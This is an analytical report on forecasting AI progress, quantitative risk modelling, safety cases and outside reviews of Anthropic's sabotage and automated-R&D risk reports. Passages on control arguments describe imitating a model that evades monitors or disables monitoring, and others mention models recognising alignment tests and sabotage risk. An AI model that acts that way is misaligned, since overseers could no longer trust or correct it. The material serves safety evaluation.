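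The Brier score is a poor measure of skill at forecasting very rare events. If a disaster doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0001, and someone who gave it 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. These scores are almost the same, even though the estimates differ tenfold, a difference that matters a great deal if they go into a risk model.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one is better by 0.02 per question on average. The gap varies from question to question, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.2. With the same significance level and power as in the uplift example, the number of questions needed to tell the two apart is

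n = (2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² = 28² = 784

Someone who answers 50 questions a year would need almost 16 years. Larger differences take fewer questions to detect. In geopolitical tournaments, researchers call the roughly 1.5 per cent of entrants who consistently do best "superforecasters". According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146 and those of regular forecasters 0.195. With the same spread, detecting a gap of that size would take about 130 questions.

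This arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI are not. One advance in training can raise scores in coding, hacking and mathematics within the same month, so a forecaster who expected it gets all of those questions right. If questions come in groups of ten, and the gaps between the two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, to about 2,900. No AI forecasting competition has resolved close to that many.

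A high place in a single contest is weak evidence of skill, because somebody would finish third among 421 people even if they were all equally skilled. High places in several contests, on different subjects and in different years, are much harder to get by luck.

Writing questions that can be scored is also a skill. OpenAI's safety framework used to rate the risk that its models could persuade people of falsehoods or manipulate them. The company dropped that category in 2025, which left a forecasting question about it without an answer. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, after a run of AI proofs, the author set out to mark the prediction wrong but found the case more ambiguous than expected.

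Some organisers settle a vague question by asking people to vote. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel when more than half of the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that beats most professionals at most desk work for a reasonable price. This guarantees an answer, but panellists are then partly forecasting what their colleagues will say. According to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an early report from this panel after a blogger, titotal, found an error involving this kind of framing.

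### Specialists and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). This led to his study in which political experts did no better than newspaper readers. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 that had a more hopeful result. Keeping score made it possible to find consistently good forecasters. They could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

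Forecasting skill from other fields didn't transfer well to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. Both groups' predictions were too low, and the actual scores fell in the far tail of their forecast distributions.

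Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a larger comparison, in which specialists and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

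| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the Olympiad result alone, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The specialists were less wrong about AI, but the two groups were level across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. By the formula above, a study with 38 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.09 or more per question, so this one can't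 rule out a modest difference between the groups.

The climate questions suggest why the specialists' lead disappeared. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much machinery would be built to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the specialists were further off. Specialists may expect faster technological progress than generalists do, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal. If so, their accuracy on AI is weaker evidence of insight than it seems.

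The institute also compared people's forecasts with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the third percentile of participants.

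### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Later surveys asked only about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the 2025 forecasts that 421 people made in a public survey. Most were fairly junior and worked or studied in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their forecasts were nearly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. They were 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions.

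| Who forecast | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey for 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey for 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey for 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey for 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Longest task completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
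| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The questions closest to an evaluator's work were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65 per cent for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30 per cent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three increases happened. The forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent each time, though three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by. Most of the error came from the last question. Epoch AI thinks respondents doubted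 that a model could give non-experts meaningful help. Respondents had also assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on dangerous skills, so they were partly forecasting the developer's conduct.

Respondents' comments show that some forecasts were careless. Some people who underestimated Cybench scores hadn't looked at the existing trend and said only that the benchmark seemed hard. On RE-Bench, a research-engineering benchmark, some forecasts were above 1.82, roughly the highest score the tasks allowed. A specialist who knew the benchmark could have caught that error quickly.

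The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey of 20 April to 11 May. When the survey began, METR's time horizon for the best model, at 80 per cent reliability, was an hour and a half. All three groups expected it to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so most of the year's predicted progress had happened with seven months to go.

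The superforecasters on the panel have revised their views more than the experts have. Between 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating of how important AI will be by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster now expects a model to manage eight-hour tasks at 80 per cent reliability by 2028, and the median expert expects this by 2030. Superforecasters may have started with too little knowledge of AI and then learned faster than the experts.

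Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts in October, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. The comparison is informal, and most of the questions he discusses concern benchmarks and revenue, which grew unusually fast. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

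Todd's explanation of his errors could help other forecasters. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as small, but on the curve that such scores tend to follow, it is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

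The Remote Labor Index shows how much the choice of curve matters. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The score had doubled four times in about a year, and a straight line extended from the early scores would have missed nearly all of the rise. But the score can double only once more before it approaches 100 per cent, so a forecast that extends the doublings will soon be wrong too.

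### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its evolving set of questions. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and others took second and fifth place. De Neufville, who wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

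*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) lists four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and bots, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals did better in all four, significantly so in three, and their lead was largest in the last. The article also casts doubt on papers that claim parity from tests on past events, because the model may have read information about the outcome.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also objects to the parity claims. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake, but one of its points is sound. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with short deadlines. "Statistically indistinguishable" can also mean there are too few questions to detect a difference, as the figure of 784 shows.

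A good AI forecaster's track record is easier to establish than a person's. The AI can answer questions quickly, and if its developers can prevent leaks, they can wipe its memory, show it only what was known on some past date, and score it on old questions. A person can't forget past outcomes, so they have to wait for new ones. A human candidate's record may now be largely the work of an AI system. To check, an employer could ask the candidate to explain a forecast and say what evidence would change it.

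### The revisions of 2026

The most closely watched forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI that can do AI research arrives in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later. The two can differ by years because the possible dates extend much further into the future than towards the present. Scoring 2027 as the group's median would therefore misrepresent its forecast.

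Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario, and later raised that to about 75 per cent. Forecasters who score themselves also choose the scoring method, which can change the result. Averaging by category gave the 65 per cent, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. One of the published graphs also contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI models could complete had grown at 1.04 times the pace the group's forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported all of this, which many forecasters wouldn't have done. A score from an outsider using rules fixed in advance would still be more convincing.

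The group's dates moved later, and then much earlier.

- At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo put his prediction at "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.
- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their dates slightly. They also described a serious weakness in their method of extending METR's trend in task length. Nobody knows what length would correspond to replacing engineers, or whether any finite length would.
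- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). In the spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had said that AI would meet the panel's definition of general intelligence in 2050. The two dates are more than 20 years apart, though the panel used a different definition and answered before the evidence that led others to revise their forecasts.

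In a METR report from early November, four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

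A calibrated forecaster will be surprised like that about once in 25 such forecasts, so it isn't proof of a bad model. But the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that people were making an update they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that the report had surprised METR's own staff, and that six weeks earlier an Anthropic document had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. He still puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, and worries that others are now updating too far.

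Access explains part of the lag. Anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump, but the results of unreleased models show a steady acceleration. Outsiders still can't check the key evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts of the report, calling them proprietary. METR also depends on the company's cooperation, and its critics doubt that it can act as a check.

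Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods use overlapping data, some of it self-reported by Anthropic and its staff, so their agreement is less reassuring than it appears. None of these forecasts has resolved, so nobody can yet say whether the revision improved them.

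### Which skill should count most

People who put forecasting skill first can point to the IARPA tournament, where good forecasters could be identified by their scores but not by their titles, and to how quickly superforecasters have caught up on AI. But most superforecasters earned that name on political questions, where predicting little change is often safest. That habit probably led them to give a 2.3 per cent chance to a result that arrived three years later. A good record in one field is therefore good evidence that a forecaster's method is sound, but weaker evidence that their forecasts will be accurate in another field.

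The argument for subject knowledge is that specialists can understand the question. They know the highest score a benchmark allows and what would count as help for someone making a weapon. However, more than 1,000 published AI researchers predicted that one milestone was about three decades away, and AI reached it within two years. Experts who build models may have little experience of forecasting their capabilities, and few have ever seen their predictions scored.

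Trend extrapolation has the best record in the institute's study, and it takes so little work that anyone can repeat it. The hard part is choosing which trend to extend. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, and that the length of task AI can handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extended benchmark trends predicted. METR's report was about Anthropic, but Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published as much detail, so the two were mostly looking at different companies. The Remote Labor Index partly answers his objection about tidy tasks because its projects are real paid work, but a freelance project with a written brief is still tidier than a job.

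Forecasts should probably start from trend extrapolation, and any forecaster who departs from the trend should explain why. Specialists are best placed to choose the trend, to spot where it will break (for instance, because a test is nearly saturated), and to explain what a score would mean for the danger in question. Proven forecasters contribute most by turning the specialists' arguments into probabilities and revising them promptly. Because median forecasts clearly beat individual ones, an evaluation body would do better to combine five competent forecasts than to search for one brilliant forecaster.

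*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends judging individuals through tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. A candidate's record is most useful when it includes the score a simple trend line would have earned on the same questions. A regulator could ask for that comparison today. A candidate who had never made it would probably not know whether their forecasts were any good.

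Accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence of who is right about the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of long-term catastrophe. Another group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent.

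## Risk analysis and safety cases: writing the argument and reviewing it

Forecasters estimate what models will be able to do, and risk analysts estimate how much harm that would cause. Somebody then has to argue that the harm is small enough to accept. Risk analysts draw on red-teaming, capability tests, uplift trials and forecasts, but they also need facts these don't provide, such as how many people would try an attack and how quickly the victims would recover.

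*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and finds no agreement on the best current practice for modelling AI risk. The paper compares two leading methods. Its authors include people who devised each of them, and the field is so small that a method's inventors are often the people best able to criticise it.

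### From test results to a risk estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out one of the two methods. All eight authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. The analyst picks a scenario, which fixes who attacks, whom they attack and how, and splits it into steps that must all succeed. Each step gets a probability, first without AI and then with it. The expected harm in a year is

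attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where attackers get stuck. But if the analyst splits it too finely, experts may imagine a different attack at each step, and the combined estimate may not match any attack that could really happen. Deciding how finely to split an attack takes practice and a good understanding of how real attacks unfold.

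Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that would create more than a 1 per cent yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack cutting off a region's water for a day. The numbers are invented. An analyst splits the attack into four steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the water company's office network | 0.30 | Tests of the model |
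| The attacker crosses into the system that runs the pumps | 0.10 | Security engineers' estimate |
| Nobody notices in time | 0.20 | Security engineers' estimate |
| Staff can't restore the supply by hand within a day | 0.25 | Plant operators' estimate |

Multiplying the four gives 0.0015 per attempt. The analyst expects two attempts a year, so the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)², or about 0.3 per cent, well inside the limit. A careful analyst would then change the inputs one at a time to see which matter.

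| What changes | Yearly chance (limit: 1%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| The model gets into every office network | Just under 1% |
| Ten attempts a year instead of two | 1.5% |
| An attacker who reaches the pumps escapes notice 60% of the time | 0.9% |
| Ten attempts, and 60% escape notice | 4.4% |

The hacking score was the only number that came from testing the model, and it could not have changed the decision by itself. Even a perfect score would keep the estimate within the limit, but seven attempts a year, rather than the two the analyst guessed, would push it over. A cheap, capable model might increase the number of attempts by helping people who couldn't have attacked before.

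The 60 per cent row concerns another common assumption, that success at one step has no bearing on the next. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs, so estimating every link is laborious. An analyst who can't estimate the links should at least show what happens if the steps' probabilities rise together.

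An upper bound is sometimes easier to defend than a probability estimate. If nobody can say how well the water company would detect or recover from an attack, the analyst can set the probabilities of the last two steps to 1. The yearly chance is then at most 5.9 per cent, far over the limit, so the case for release depends on the water company's defenders. The developer would have to find out how good they are before relying on them.

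Comparing one scenario with the whole limit can also mislead. Murray and colleagues' categories of attacker, target and method give 560 combinations in cybersecurity alone, and analysts can model only a few of them. If the water attack is one of ten similar scenarios that share the 1 per cent limit equally, its share is 0.1 per cent, and the original estimate of 0.3 per cent exceeds it. Participants in the workshop warned that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on risk, which is of little use for showing that a system is safe.

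There is often no numerical limit on acceptable risk. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but AI developers' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do and leave open how much harm is acceptable. An analyst can still rank dangers and safeguards, but can't say that a risk is acceptable until somebody with the authority to set a limit has done so.

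### Getting probabilities from experts

Most steps have no record of past events to count, so analysts ask experts for estimates. This is established practice in other fields. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates to judge the risk of power plants.

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, and revise them, and then the analyst combines the revised figures. For each quantity, the experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at one step if a given test task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

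For a risk model with 20 inputs, each at five levels of AI ability, an expert makes 100 estimates per round. With four numbers per estimate and two rounds, each expert gives 800 numbers. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, and few people know both.

Even those specialists may be bad at stating probabilities, because they have rarely had to do it. Murray and colleagues gave them calibration exercises and had superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussions. This is a good use of forecasters, who can notice that a range is too narrow without knowing how to write malware. Jackson and colleagues say it is an open question whether forecasters could replace the specialists.

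*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, much-publicised failure. It recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's probability as a starting belief and update it with data. Suppose experts estimate that a test run has a 0.3 probability of success, and the analyst gives their estimate the same weight as 10 test runs. If 18 of 30 actual runs then succeed, the combined estimate is (3 + 18) ÷ (10 + 30), or about 0.53. Had the analyst given the experts' estimate the weight of 100 runs, the result would have been (30 + 18) ÷ (100 + 30), or about 0.37, so a reader can't tell from the final figure alone how much of it is opinion.

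Murray and colleagues also tested one of their expert reviewers, a cybersecurity specialist. They gave him 12 probabilities to check, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test was tiny, with one person and three errors, and an examiner would also need to count the sound estimates he disputed, since someone who objects to everything would catch every fake. But planting errors is an easy way to find out whether a reviewer is reading critically, and regulators could copy it.

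Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Its estimates rose sensibly with task difficulty and closely matched the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. The two groups had disagreed, so matching one of them doesn't show that the model was right. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems giving the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed for danger. Developers and regulators can use such estimates to find out which inputs deserve a human expert's time, but they shouldn't use them to settle a release decision.

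### The parts of a safety case

A risk estimate can serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which criticises how AI researchers have adopted the idea. Feakins and Habli work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, and Morgan works in its law school.

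A safety case has a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions, and a good one also lists the objections that could defeat it. Here is an invented example that relies on a model being unable to do something.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the model without extra safeguards won't enable unskilled people to take over company networks. |
| Argument | Taking over a network means spreading from one machine to others. Unskilled people can't do this alone, so if the model can't do it either, they will fail. |
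| Evidence | In 200 attempts on 20 simulated networks, with good tools and a generous token limit, the model never managed it. |
| Assumptions | The simulated networks are no harder than real ones, the model tried its best, and nobody will soon find a much better way to use it. |
| Objections | A user could pay a criminal to do this one step, or download a program that does it. |

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework that supported the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence. Test results can't support such a claim without an explanation of why passing or failing the tests is evidence about real attacks. In the example, the objections challenge that explanation, not the evidence. A user may be able to buy a step that the model can't do, so the writer has to narrow the claim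 or show that the step is hard to buy.

A reviewer should also ask how much the evidence proves. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But attempts on the same network aren't independent, so in the worst case the 200 attempts count as only 20, one for each network, and the rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Either rate would be high enough to be useful to an attacker with thousands of possible targets.

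The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, but a reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the reasoning has a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the possible flaw, so finding flaws can be more useful than refining the estimate.

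### When a developer can no longer claim inability

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model can't cause the harm. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but can be trusted not to. The paper focuses on inability arguments in cybersecurity because a template existed and it treats good inability arguments as a near-term priority.

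Inability is the simplest of the three to show, since failures on well-made tests are direct evidence, but it gets harder to argue with each new model. Models often start passing these tests before they become dangerous, and the tests can then no longer show that they are safe. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. To show that the model could not automate research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

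A control argument needs different people. Someone has to imitate a model that is trying to get past the monitors, which resembles red-teaming, and then argue that the imitation was at least as good at evading them as the real model would be. Security engineers have to check that the model can't reach the monitoring system or switch it off. The writer also has to say what happens when a monitor raises an alarm outside working hours, which depends on staffing and organisation.

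Arguments that a model is trustworthy are harder still to write. The writers need to know how training shapes a model's behaviour, how to look for hidden aims, and how to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test would also do so outside it. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 often recognised an alignment test, which shows how weak evidence from such tests can be. Few people have all of these skills, and most of those who do have had them for only a few years. A virologist who is well qualified to judge whether a model understands viruses may have nothing to contribute to a safety case that rests on the model's motives.

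Analysts also have to decide how to treat surprises. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating of misalignment risk after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low". This was sound practice because the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt its reasoning, and a possible flaw in that reasoning adds to the risk even when nobody has found it.

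### Why the writer and the reviewer should be different people

The writer of a safety case needs to know the system in detail, turn a vague worry into a claim that evidence could refute, get honest answers from colleagues, and be willing to record an assumption that makes the case look weaker. Feakins and colleagues argue that the work should begin before training, because developers make many of the decisions that affect safety long before release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering choices throughout its development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence.

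A reviewer's main skill is noticing what others missed, such as a danger nobody listed, a step that a criminal could buy instead of carrying out, or a figure that everyone copied from one early guess. Reviewers must also be able to recompute the statistics, ask for the raw records, and tell a powerful client that its case fails.

The same person could learn both to write and to review safety cases, but shouldn't do both on one case. After months of building an argument, a writer may no longer notice what it assumes. Kahneman and Klein found that professionals' confidence in their judgments is poor evidence that those judgments are sound, and the same applies to a writer's confidence in a safety case. Safety engineers use the phrase "paper safety" for cases that exist only to confirm a decision already taken, and writers who review their own work could easily produce one.

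Workshop participants said that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some proposed that developers build the first risk models and that outsiders challenge or extend them with their own information. This seems sensible, since the developer knows its system best, but the outsiders must be free to add scenarios that the developer left out. Otherwise they can only check the developer's analysis of the scenarios it chose.

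### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published several outside reviews of such arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did the same for Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have improved parts of the report.

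METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the staff survey, rates each main claim on three questions: whether the report explains the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the reviewers agree with the claim given everything they know. Because the reviewers answered these separately, they could agree that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low while finding the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

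Their objections show what a competent reviewer looks for. The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, the true figure could still have been 40 per cent, which is not very low. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to rule a danger level in or out, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

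Five participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic went back to them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, and that none of the participants thought the model met it. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. The reviewers also doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their own work, because developers had misjudged it in METR's trial.

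Recognising another objection takes knowledge of AI research. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Someone trained only in statistics would have caught the problem with the 50 per cent option but probably missed this one.

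Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, on the theory that models would automate it first. METR's reviewers thought this was likely but said they hadn't investigated it deeply because they lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Disclosing such gaps helps a regulator decide which experts to consult next.

METR also disclosed other weaknesses in the review. It received the private evidence on 6 March and delivered its final versions more than seven weeks later, on 27 April, when the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months. METR agreed partly because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field. Reviewers deciding before a release wouldn't have that evidence. By the time METR finished, Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review didn't cover.

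The other weakness is that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research showing that many audits described as external were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and sometimes could block bad results.

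Anthropic gave the unredacted risk report on Mythos Preview to an internal Stress-Testing Team, planned to give it to some outsiders, and asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. The August report included a review by Claude, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. A model can read far more of these than a person can and may find contradictions a person would miss. But Claude can't be independent of Anthropic, which trained it, and its own trustworthiness was part of what was being assessed.

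### What established industries ask of reviewers

Other industries have employed independent safety assessors for decades. The *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) comes from the ISA Working Group, a British group supported by four professional bodies in engineering, safety and computing. The group revised the code after the Haddon-Cave inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people aboard. The inquiry found the aircraft's safety case riddled with errors.

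The code's ten requirements cover professional conduct, independence, competence, communication, proportionality, advice, integrity, the priority of safety, escalation, and planning. Several answer questions that people in AI evaluation still debate.

- On competence, the code says that one person is unlikely to know enough to assess a complex system, so the team as a whole must. The team should justify its competence in writing, for the particular system, and bring in specialists where it falls short. The person in charge would typically be a chartered engineer or equivalent.
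- On communication, assessors must separate fact and evidence from opinion and judgement.
- On advice, they may explain good practice in general but shouldn't tell the client which design to choose, because they might later have to judge their own suggestion.
- On escalation, if the client rejects their safety findings, they must try to make sure that the people responsible for safety know the implications.

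METR's reviews would do fairly well by these standards. METR separates evidence from agreement and admits gaps in its competence, although under the code it should have found a cybersecurity specialist rather than leave a claim uninvestigated. Anthropic's right of veto would be a problem. Escalation would be another, because the code assumes a safety authority exists to receive the assessor's warning, and a reviewer of an AI company may be able to warn only the public.

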